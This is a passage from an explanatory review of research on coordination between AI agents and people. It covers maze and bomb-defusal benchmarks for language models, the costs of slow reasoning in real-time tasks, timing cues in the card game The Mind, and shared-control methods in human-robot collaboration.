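| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

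A stronger partner helped the weaker model in all five pairs, and in four of them the score was higher when the stronger model started. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when each worked with a copy of itself, but it was a worse partner for Flash-Lite, whichever model started. Pro's messages were often short, which worked well with another copy of Pro but made the task harder for a weaker model.

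The score rose substantially when o3 wrote only the first message, which set out how to describe the maze, and a weaker model then took over. At that point o3 had seen only its own partial map, so it could not have given its partner the solution. Bringing in o3 later helped less, especially after two weak models had been talking for a while.

Across 53 pairings, scores were higher when the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them (r = 0.69). The link remained in a further analysis that controlled for model strength, but this doesn't prove that better grounding caused the higher scores.

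Newer models can have the same problem. In the follow-up by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of mazes when it had the complete map, but two copies with partial maps solved almost none when they sent each other their full responses. The copies did better when they exchanged only probabilities for the next move and a small program corrected these using past results. However, much of this gain came from the fact that the correct move in these mazes is down or right 97% of the time. A rule that replaced every suggestion to go up or left with an even choice between down and right worked about as well for this model.

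### When a message has to pass through someone else

In the mazes, either partner can at least send the other any message it likes. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, remove this possibility. Three copies of a model have to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wires:

- The observer sees the bomb and can speak and gesture, but can't hear.
- The reader has the manual and can hear and see gestures, but can't see the bomb or speak.
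- The cutter can touch the bomb, speak and hear, but can't see.

Suppose the light on the bomb is green. The observer tells the reader, who looks up the rule and finds that the team must cut the yellow wire. The cutter can't see gestures, so the reader signals the answer to the observer. The observer then has to convert "yellow" into a position, such as "wire 2", because the cutter can't see colours. The gestures are 42 hand symbols with no fixed meaning, so the team also needs a code.

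Li and colleagues tested seven models in 216 games each.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Bombs defused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | On | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | On | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | On | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | On | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Off | 20.4 |

The table is not a fair ranking, because three models ran without extended reasoning and the researchers did not test the most capable models available. They also included no human comparison.

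Some teams invented elaborate codes. One reader sent the names of three colours in Morse code without any prior agreement. The observer recognised it, and the team defused the bomb in three rounds. Another reader correctly encoded its whole table of rules in 21 gestures but explained the code only in its private reasoning. The observer thought the gestures spelled "THE" and kept asking for more until the team ran out of rounds.

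This kind of mistake was common. In 74% of the 771 lost games, an agent acted on a guess about what a gesture meant or passed the guess on as fact. In 67%, an agent relied on something a teammate couldn't do, for example by naming a colour to the cutter or waiting for the reader to speak. In 54%, an agent failed to give a needed fact to the right teammate. Language models made most of these classifications. The study doesn't report how often the same mistakes occurred in games the team won.

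More detailed advice did not help GPT-5.6 Luna, which defused 40.7% of bombs without hints but only 20.8% with a step-by-step guide to who should tell whom what. With the guide, its teams made fewer wrong cuts but ran out of rounds twice as often. The added instructions in PARLEY did help, so the effect of such advice seems to depend on the task, the model and the advice itself. Sanzaru limits the number of rounds but gives agents time to think in each one, whereas partners in the bomb-defusing benchmark GPTNT work against a live countdown.

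### Weak skills or a poor model of the partner?

Li and colleagues also let one GPT-5.6 Luna agent see the bomb, read the manual and cut the wires. It defused 90% of the bombs, compared with 41% for the team of three. Bombs that the single agent couldn't defuse therefore account for at most about a sixth of the team's failures. The rest arise from having to coordinate. The limit on rounds makes coordination harder, but teams can still succeed within it, as Gemini's team did on 86% of the bombs.

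How much teamwork lowered Luna's success rate depended on the puzzle. When the light kept changing colour, Luna defused every bomb alone but fewer than a third as a team, because an instruction could be out of date by the time it reached the cutter. In simpler puzzles that required remembering a sequence of flashes, Luna succeeded 44% of the time both alone and as a team. The team failed those puzzles because of weak memory, which a better understanding of its partners would not have fixed.

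Across all seven models, the raters attributed about 60% of losses to communication, 25% to reasoning, and most of the rest to agents that had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation. For Gemini, the most successful model, communication accounted for 30% of losses and reasoning for 60%. Once a team can communicate reliably, the limits of its individual members account for a larger share of its losses.

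Individual ability and partner modelling are hard to separate completely, because working out what a partner knows also takes reasoning. Qwen's success rate in Sanzaru rose from 20.4% to 59.7% when its reasoning was unlimited. But a model can be good at a task and still not tell its partner what it needs, as happened in the mazes.

Individual weakness probably played a larger part with GPT-4o in PARLEY. In Grid Coordination, 27% of pairs failed even though neither agent had hidden information to share, and almost all the misread pictures came from this task. The models that worked with people may also have misread pictures of the puzzle pieces or baskets, so their poor results may not be due to a poor understanding of the human partner.

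## What changes when one partner is much faster?

The bomb task in Sanzaru does not advance while the players think, but in a task that does, a partner can have the right information and choose the right action, yet still act too late.

### Delay, rate and thinking time

"Fast" can mean three things. Reaction delay is the time between an event and the response to it. The program in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted to its opponent in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people. Rate of action is the number of actions an agent takes per minute. According to *At Human Speed* (2018), top players of the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400, while a program that acts on every second frame takes 1,800. A higher rate isn't always an advantage, since the professionals act only when they need to. Thinking time is how long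 an agent takes to choose an action. In tests reported in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response.

An agent can be fast in one sense and slow in another. A language model types much faster than most people, but it may think for several seconds before it starts.

The result depends on how old the information behind an action is when the action takes effect. Pan and colleagues call this the action age. It includes the thinking time and any wait until the game accepts the next command. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left when that was safe, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn led it into a fatal obstacle.

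### Landing a spacecraft with a slower partner

Suppose a program and a person share the split spacecraft controls of Simmons and colleagues. The program controls the main engine, the person controls the side thrusters, and the craft starts to tilt at frame 100. The program can respond at frame 101, but the person needs 7 to 9.5 frames, so their correction arrives between frames 107 and 110. By then the program has made at least six more decisions. If it has kept the engine on, it has also pushed the tilted craft sideways, and the person's correction may no longer be the right one.

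Simmons and colleagues prepare agents to work with slower partners by training them with simulated partners that have human limits. A simulated partner takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to perceive and decide, and another 60 to 80 to press the key. These times and the recovery pause after each press vary from press to press, with occasional longer lapses. The partner must also hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds.

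The simulated partner also overlooks small changes. It notices a new speed only if the difference is at least 7 to 11% of the last speed it registered, with a fixed minimum for slow movement. For tilt, the threshold is about 2.6 to 4.6 degrees. It drops to a half or a quarter of that when the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles best there. Gradual changes add up until the partner notices them. Each partner has its own delays and thresholds.

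To check whether these partners play like people, the researchers had 20 newcomers fly the craft alone and compared their play with that of simulated pilots on 22 features. On a combined measure of difference, people were 4.1 from the pilots with human limits and 7.4 from the pilots without them, while two random halves of the human group differed by 1.2. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times per second, compared with 1.6 for the limited pilots and 6.1 for the unlimited ones. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, and the limited pilots took only 131. That is less than the pilots' own reaction delay, so they must often have anticipated the tilt, possibly because the researchers filtered the angle the pilots received but not its rate of change.

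The agent in training controls the main engine and works with 45 of these partners in random order. The partners no longer learn. The researchers compared this with three other methods:

- Fictitious Co-Play, with 15 partners saved at three stages of training. The researchers left out completely untrained partners, because these crashed the craft whatever the agent did.
- Population-based training (PBT), in which each agent trains with 45 others from a population of 46.
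- Ordinary joint training (MARL), in which two agents learn together and take turns updating.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them with unfamiliar partners of all four kinds, in 96,000 flights. The table shows average scores. An unlimited pilot flying alone scores about 286. The last column is derived from the differences the researchers report.

| Training method | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Partners with human limits |
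|---|---|---|---|
| Partners with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | 203.4 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | 192.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 182.6 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | 173.5 |

Every agent did worst with partners that had human limits. Agents that had trained with such partners did better with them than the Fictitious Co-Play and MARL agents, but their lead over PBT could be due to chance. They were also the only agents that did better with other kinds of partner than with their own, partly because their own kind was the hardest to work with. When Simmons and colleagues compared pairs of agents using partners new to both, the agents trained with limited partners did about as well as PBT and Fictitious Co-Play. Training with slow partners therefore did not make agents worse with fast ones, but it helped only modestly with slow ones.

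All the partners in these tests were programs. The researchers plan a study in which 100 people will fly alone and with agents from each method, but they had not run it when they published these results.

### When the slow partner is the one that reasons

Language models are often the slower partner. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models on 50 computer tasks, such as winning an auction or steering a snake. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it thought, but 14% when the clock kept running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%.

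Faster computers would solve only part of this problem. In a third version, where the clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens a model wrote, regardless of server speed, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% and Gemini 34%. More reasoning can even be harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58% with more reasoning when the clock was stopped but fell from 16% to 8% when it was running. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini noted the limit but exceeded it, spending 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates.

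Whether people or models are faster depends on the task. In the games, 27 human participants acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72% of the time. The models acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, and the best succeeded 31.7% of the time. On the web tasks, where players first had to understand unfamiliar rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. When a person and a model work together, either could therefore be the slower partner at different moments.

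Tests that pause for each decision can also lead people to choose the wrong teammate. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. No model they tested averaged more than 16.6, so speed alone was not enough for a high score.

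A slow agent may be dangerous to work beside even if it finishes the job. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that AI-controlled robots in a simulation completed about as many tasks when the world kept moving as when it paused (94.1% and 91.3%). But with the world moving, collisions rose more than twelvefold, and the share of tasks completed without any safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

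### Defusing a bomb against the clock

Communication also takes time. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) measured how that time affects pairs of models playing the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One model, the defuser, sees one side of a bomb at a time and can turn it, press buttons and cut wires. The other, the expert, has the manual but can't see the bomb, and can only send messages or wait. The team loses if it makes three mistakes or the countdown ends.

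In the live version of the bomb-defusal task, both agents act in parallel and the countdown continues while they write. In the paused version, the countdown stops while they write, and each of the defuser's turns takes three seconds off the clock. The researchers used ten bombs with three or four puzzles each, and paired each of five models with a copy of itself. None of the models defused a bomb live. With the pause, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one each. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 bombs live, but they spoke to each other, whereas the models had to write.

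Bombs with only one puzzle give a clearer picture:

| Model | Clock running: bombs defused (%) | Clock paused: bombs defused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| Average | 9.5 | 24.4 |

In one puzzle, the defuser has to click through letters until they spell a password. Sonnet solved it every time with the pause, but only 20% of the time live because it was too slow. It needed about 44 clicks on average and managed only 34 before time ran out.

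Stopping the clock raised the average success rate by 15 percentage points, but three quarters of the single-puzzle bombs still exploded, so most failures had causes other than the clock. On the larger bombs, mistakes caused 34% of losses with the clock running and 50% with it stopped. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 10% to 67%. Many teams that ran out of time would have made a fatal mistake if they had had longer.

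The models are older than those in Tang and colleagues' tests, and Parekh and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning because it took about a minute per turn. The two partners were about equally fast, at least when they were copies of the same model. GPTNT therefore shows what happens when a whole team is too slow for its task, but not how a quick person would cope with a slow expert.

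### What a pause communicates

Time can also carry information between partners. In the card game *The Mind*, players must play numbered cards in ascending order without speaking or signalling. There are no turns, so the only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studied a two-player version with cards from 1 to 100.

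A simple strategy is for each player to wait in proportion to the gap between their lowest card and the last card played. At half a second per step, a player whose lowest card is 30 waits five seconds after a 20 is played. This works perfectly if both players keep the same tempo, but it doesn't use what a player could infer from their partner's silence.

A Bayesian player uses the silence as evidence about the partner's cards. In the researchers' model, the probability that a partner whose lowest card is k is still silent after t seconds is exp(−(t / (τ(k − c)))²), where c is the last card played and τ is the partner's tempo in seconds per step. Suppose the partner's lowest card is equally likely to be 24 or 60. With τ = 0.5, the probability that the partner is still silent after 2.65 seconds is 0.17 if that card is the 24 and 0.98 if it is the 60. The player is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.17)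 = 85% sure that the partner holds the 60. The researchers' Bayesian player acts at that level of confidence, so it plays its 30 after 2.65 seconds instead of five.

This inference depends on knowing how fast the partner is. If the partner takes a full second per step, the 60 is only 61% likely after the same silence, so a player who puts down the 30 will be wrong almost four times in ten. Some of the researchers' programs therefore update their estimate of the tempo. After each card, they divide the waiting time by the gap between the last two cards and move their estimate 30% of the way toward the result.

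Yang and colleagues had 150 people each play ten levels with one of five programs: two that waited in proportion to the gap, two Bayesian ones, and one that acted at random. They then tested AI models with the same programs. Both people and models generally did best with the Bayesian partners. The Bayesian strategy also best described how the larger models played, and how people played with all but the simpler partners.

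People learned more about their partner during the game than GPT-6 Astra did. Between the first and last third of their cards, the share people played too early fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with partners that waited in proportion to the gap, and from 14.6% to 10.7% with Bayesian partners. GPT-6 Astra's share went from 9.5% to 9.4% with the proportional partners and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian ones. The model made fewer errors from the start, so it had less to gain from adapting, and its improvement with Bayesian partners was not much smaller than people's. But people were the only group whose success rate rose with all five partners. Some participants also tried to influence their partner, including one who "tried to get my partner to slow down by pausing between cards".

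The models judged time less reliably. Those that played in real time on the same screen as people succeeded about as often as people did but took much longer to finish. Others received a text prompt at each simulated time step asking whether to wait or play, so thinking used no game time. The best of these matched or beat people, but their waiting times changed a lot when the prompts came every quarter of a second instead of every second. They seemed to respond partly to how often they had been asked, and not only to how long they had waited.

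Nobody in this study played with a live human partner, so it doesn't show whether a person and a model would learn to read each other's pauses. Each could easily misread the other, because a person may hesitate when they are unsure, while a model may be slow only because its server is busy.

### Slowing down, predicting and planning ahead

The most direct remedy is to slow the faster partner. An experimenter can make the game wait until everyone has acted, as in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, but real tasks seldom allow this. In *Human–AI collaboration*, Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026) built an agent that, before choosing its next target, pauses for about as long as the person took over their last five choices.

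People who are physically linked adjust to each other without instructions. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) connected the wrists of ten pairs with a virtual elastic band and asked them to move a cursor at their own pace. The slower partner strongly influenced the pair's speed, but without added resistance both partners moved faster than they had alone. An agent that copied a person's solo speed might therefore be slower than necessary. However, two people differ much less in speed than a person and a program do, and the linked partners could feel each other's movements.

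Slowing an agent down can also make it less competent. The Super Smash Bros. program played fairly well with a delay of two or four frames but much worse with six to ten. Six to ten frames is about 100 to 170 milliseconds, which is still faster than a person reacts. A designer could instead delay only the actions the agent initiates and let it react quickly when something is about to go wrong.

Another option is to keep the agent fast and have it predict what the slower partner will do. The spacecraft agents learned to do this, but they still scored about 60 points less with slow partners than with others. *At Human Speed* suggests that human delays are hard to model in real time because they vary, and that having the agent act less often may be more practical. Prediction also can't give the person time to object. Many robotics researchers instead use shared control, in which the machine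 can correct the person's movements directly.

If the slow partner is the better planner, it can hand over larger chunks of work. A model that needs 19 seconds per decision can keep up with a game that requires one action per second if it plans 19 actions at a time. But the first action is then based on information that is 19 seconds old, and the last on information that is almost 38 seconds old. Larger chunks therefore suit predictable tasks. They also give a human partner more to check at once.

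A fast agent can act while a slower one is still planning. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) tested language models in a real-time version of Overcooked and found that small models responded quickly but achieved almost nothing, while capable ones responded too late. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) combines quick reactions with longer planning in one agent, AgileThinker, which did better than either approach alone as tasks got harder and time got shorter.

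The slow partner can also do its work before the task starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score in new live games had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, and the same instructions raised the average scores of three other models. This avoids the delay, but the slow partner can't help with a situation it didn't foresee. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) suggests that a large model could also handle rare cases while a fast one does the routine work, but doesn't test this arrangement. In its simulated conveyor belt, a default action replaces any late decision, so even a better decision has no effect if it misses the deadline.

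## What has human-robot research found about sharing control?

Because both partners command the same movements under shared control, the machine needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

### What each partner lacks

People and robots often have trouble with different parts of a task. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of landing a drone. A person struggles to control several movements at once, while a program lacks information about which landing site suits the person's plans. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), the pilots found it hard to judge depth, while the program had two depth cameras but had to infer from the pilot's commands which of nine platforms to land on. With the program's help, the 28 participants' success rate rose from 51.4% to 98.2%.

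Either the person or the robot can have the advantage in strength, reach or precision. A robot arm can reach things for someone who can't move their own arms, but it may be too weak to lift a full bottle at full stretch. It can move and turn its hand in six ways at once, while a person with a simple joystick controls two at a time. But if the robot gets an object's position wrong from its camera image, the person may notice that the hand is slightly off target.

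Designers can divide authority in three ways:

- Blending: both partners command the same movements, and the machine combines their commands.
- Traded control: one partner has control at a time. The robot might take over when the person presses a button, or when it is confident enough about what they want.
- Partitioned control: each partner has its own movements, as with the split spacecraft controls.

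In the research Simmons and colleagues review, people with traded control took back large parts of the task because they didn't trust the machine or because predicting it took too much effort. Partitioned control prevents this, but neither partner can correct the other's mistakes.

### Blending two commands

In the simplest blend, the machine executes

c = (1 − w)u + wr,

where u is the person's command, r is the robot's command and w is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. In many systems, w grows with the robot's confidence about the person's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested a version that measures confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cut-off. If D is 30 cm, confidence is zero at 30 cm and 0.8 at 6 cm.

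Blending can be dangerous because the system doesn't check whether the combined command is safe. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, an equal blend of the two commands leads straight into it. Help may also arrive too late. In an experiment with a feeding robot, the blending system assisted only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping.

### Helping before the goal is clear

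Javdani and colleagues developed a method that can help before the robot is confident about any single goal. The robot gives each possible goal g a probability, its belief in that goal. After each joystick input u, it updates these beliefs in the same way as an agent updates its list of teammate types:

P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) · P(g), where P(u | g) is approximated by exp(V_g − Q_g(u)).

V_g is the lowest cost at which the person could still reach goal g, and Q_g(u) is the cost if they start with input u. An input that wastes effort toward a goal therefore makes that goal seem less likely to the robot. Suppose a person wants one of two bites of food, A or B, and the robot considers both equally likely. The person pushes the joystick in a direction that is ideal for A but adds 0.85 units of cost for B. The robot's belief in A rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.85)) ≈ 0.7, and its belief in B falls to 0.3.

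The robot then chooses the action a with the lowest average cost, Σ_g P(g) · C_g(a), where C_g(a) is the cost of that action if the goal is g. In this example, the cost is the number of seconds left until the fork reaches the food:

| Robot's move | If the goal is A | If the goal is B | Average with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward A | 7 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Toward B | 12 | 7 | 10.5 |
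| Forward, closer to both | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The robot moves forward because this is useful whichever goal is correct, even though A is more likely. It would head for A only if it were more than 80% confident that A was the goal. A system that waited for 80% confidence before helping would not have started to help yet.

Sometimes no move helps with both goals, for example when the bites are on opposite sides of the fork. In the researchers' implementation, each distant goal pulls the arm in proportion to its probability, so the two pulls would partly cancel, leaving a net pull of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 toward A.

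The robot updates its belief only from the person's inputs, not from how the arm moves. Otherwise it would count its own movement toward A as evidence that the person wants A. To keep the calculation fast, the method assumes that the goal will become known at the next step, so the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants.

In a first experiment, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to make a robot arm grasp three objects. They were faster and used the joysticks less with the goal-belief method than with blending, but they felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though this preference could be due to chance. One participant said of the goal-belief method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

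The second experiment used a harder task, in which twenty-three able-bodied participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They tried direct control, blending, the goal-belief method and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. Full autonomy was fastest, followed by the goal-belief method. Blending was not significantly faster than direct control, probably because it did not help with the hardest part, turning the fork at the start.

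Participants succeeded more often with the goal-belief method than with blending or direct control. Its average success rate was also slightly higher than full autonomy's, though this could be chance. The researchers suggest that people corrected small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. People felt less in control the more the robot did, but this time they preferred the goal-belief method to blending. Participants disagreed about full autonomy, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

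### Learning when to overrule the person

The goal-belief method needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer toward them. Reddy and colleagues built a program that needs neither. It learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring, treating the person's command as one more observation. It then rules out actions that are much worse than the best one and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command. An action a is acceptable if

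Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ)(Q_max − Q_min),

where Q(a) is its expected reward, Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values among the available actions, and τ is the program's tolerance for inferior commands. With τ = 0, the program always takes its own best action. With τ = 1, the person has full control.

Suppose the values range from 0 to 10 and τ is 0.6, so any action worth at least 4 is acceptable. The program executes a command worth 5 unchanged, even though a better one exists. If the command is worth only 2, the program might keep the person's steering and change only the engine setting. It stays close to the command because people steer by watching what their commands do. If the program kept ignoring their commands, people would lose this feedback and their commands would become less useful.

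The researchers tested the program in Lunar Lander, the game on which the split spacecraft controls are based. Only the person could see where to land. Twelve participants flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the program, and all of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. With the program's help, they also succeeded more often than the program did alone, so there was complementarity, but they crashed more often than it did. The program also helped a simulated pilot that was often late to change its action, raising the success rate from 15% to 29% and reducing crashes from 75% to 19%.

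Four people then used the method to land a real drone with its camera facing a chosen object. They tended to turn the camera first and then let the program fly to the landing pad. Although each person shared control of every movement with the program, the two in effect divided the task by ability. With only four participants, this is weak evidence that people will generally divide tasks this way.

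### When the person has the worse plan

All these methods help people reach a goal they have chosen, but the robot may know a better one. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a person and a robot carry a table through a door, and the table moves only if they agree on which way to turn it. The robot should face the door so that its sensors can detect the exit, but the person may want to turn the table the other way.

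The robot estimates the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that they will switch to its strategy after a disagreement. Suppose it starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, so the average is 0.5. If the person keeps to their own strategy after one disagreement, the average falls to 0.25, and after a second it falls to 0.17. The robot keeps to the better strategy while the person seems likely to switch, and otherwise adopts the person's strategy. The researchers call this mutual adaptation because both partners may adapt.

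An online experiment tested a mutually adaptive robot with 69 people, who chose actions and watched videos of the results. With this robot, 57% switched to the better strategy, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so people had to switch to finish the task, but they trusted it less than the adaptive one.

An earlier version considered only the last move. In 23% of pilot trials, the person and the robot kept switching at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. The robot could then mistake a stubborn person for an adaptable one, so the researchers extended its memory to three moves.

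In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. The robot could reach the better bottle without the person's agreement, so the researchers added a penalty for overruling the person. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other was worth 10. Each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32 points, so just over three such steps would cancel the benefit of the better bottle.

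In the last of three trials, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot guided it to the better bottle. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed their wishes ever changed their goal. Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went for the better bottle, and not significantly less than the one that followed them. The researchers had designated whichever bottle the person hadn't chosen as the better one, so the experiment shows that many people will follow a robot's lead but doesn't show whether they can tell when they should.

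The robot can also speak. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), 151 people did the table-carrying task online. With a silent robot, 60% switched to its strategy. When the robot could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched. When it could instead claim to know the best way, 79% switched, not significantly more than with the silent robot. Several participants doubted the claim, which came with no reason they could check.

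### Showing intentions and limits

People also need to work out what the robot is doing. Legible motion is movement that makes the robot's goal easy to guess. It reverses the goal-belief method, because the robot chooses a path that quickly raises the person's belief in its actual goal. If two cups stand close together, the shortest path to the right-hand one may at first look like a path to either. A legible path swings further to the right, which takes longer but shows the person sooner which cup to leave for the robot. Javdani and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Dragan and others in which such exaggerated movements helped people predict a robot's goal faster and more accurately. According to *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), legible motion also improves joint performance.

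A robot may also need to show what it can't do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a person puts cups in one bin while a robot puts bottles in another. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock the cup bin off the table, or that it can't lift the far bottle when that bottle is full. The table of results shows how many objects end up in the bins.

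| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the robot's model, each failure has a 90% chance of teaching the person how to respond to that action. Over three rounds, trying both bottles every time gives the team an expected 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56 objects. Picking up only the near bottle gives 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78, and doing nothing gives 6. The robot should therefore let itself fail in the first round. With only two rounds, the same strategies give 3.6, 3.8 and 4, so it should do nothing. As with the slot machine lessons, showing the person a failure is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain.

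The researchers tested this with 60 people. The comparison robot assumed that any failure would reveal all its limits, so it began with the near bottle. When this robot had to infer what people had learned, six out of ten still didn't know in the second round that they should empty the far bottle. Teams whose robot demonstrated the specific problem earned 42% more in this setting, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next. But the experimenter told participants about the motor's limits after a failure, and fewer might have understood without this explanation.

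*Expressing Robot Incapability* describes a way to generate movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. Observers identified the task and the cause of failure better from these movements than from a robot that repeated the failed action. A robot that can talk could instead ask for help, for example by asking a person to empty a bottle that is too heavy for it to lift.

### Dividing the work by ability

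Once the partners know each other's limits, they can divide the work accordingly. *How to be Helpful?* uses a typical assembly task in which a person and a robot build a small table with 16 screws. The person does the complex screwdriver work, and the robot helps with simpler tasks.

A robot can save time even if it is slower at everything. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to fetch each of four table legs and 30 seconds to screw it on. Working alone, the person needs 160 seconds. The robot can't use a screwdriver and takes 20 seconds to fetch a leg. If the person fetches the first leg and the robot fetches the other three while the person works, the job takes 10 + 4 × 30 = 130 seconds.

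The partners also have to stay out of each other's way. Javdani and colleagues had 28 people tie ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. One version used the goal-belief method to move toward boxes the person was unlikely to want next. The others followed a fixed order or committed to a box once they were 50% sure of the person's choice. With the goal-belief robot, people spent less time waiting and less time dangerously close to the robot's hand. Results for total time were mixed, because the robot that committed to a box could plan faster movements.

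In these tasks, the designers knew in advance what each partner could do, but the household robot in Tisnikar and colleagues' 2026 study, described earlier, has to learn this as it works.

### Resisting the robot and relying on it

In the grasping experiment, people who preferred blending often pushed against the goal-belief robot. One such participant was still faster with its help, so resisting the robot takes effort but doesn't always slow people down. Taking back control completely does more harm, because the team then loses whatever the machine does better.

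People may also be right to resist. When the feeding robot misjudged the position of the food, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such conflicts and help less.

Other participants let the robot do most of the work and used the joystick only to correct it. In the feeding experiment, eight of the 22 people whose results counted never switched between sets of movements when they used the goal-belief method. Relying on the robot this way is efficient if people notice its mistakes, but sharing control may make those mistakes less obvious. Five of the eight people who failed at least once under full autonomy criticised the algorithm, but under shared control people did not blame the robot for its errors. The researchers also cite Gombolay and others, who found that people would let a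 robot assign tasks if the team worked more smoothly, but were then less aware of what was going on.

People over-rely on a robot when they follow it even though it is wrong. Measuring this requires trials in which the robot is wrong. In the table-carrying experiments, the robot's preferred strategy was always the better one, so it is unclear how many of the people who obeyed its commands would also have obeyed bad commands.

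## What do people want from a teammate that outperforms them?

In the robot-arm experiment described above, people grasped objects faster with the more active robot but tended to prefer the less active one. Simple games are useful for studying such preferences because researchers can change one rule in an agent's program and see how it affects both the score and people's opinions.

### Catching targets beside a better player

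Mayer and colleagues built a game in which a person and an AI agent move around a circular arena and intercept moving targets worth up to 15 points each. The person clicks on a target and the game steers them toward it, so the skill is in choosing targets. The goal is to maximize the team score, but the screen also shows individual scores. A new target appears only when an old one leaves the arena, or would have left if nobody had caught it. Catching targets faster therefore doesn't make new ones appear sooner, and each target the agent catches leaves one fewer for the person.

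All five agents use the same search program, which plans up to three targets ahead:

- Ignorant takes no account of the person and may go for a target they have already chosen.
- Omit leaves the person's chosen target alone, along with any others on the person's way to it.
- Divide does the same and also stays out of the person's half of the arena.
- Delay is Omit with the human-paced pauses described earlier.
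- Bottom-Feeder is Omit with the values reversed, so it goes for the targets worth least.

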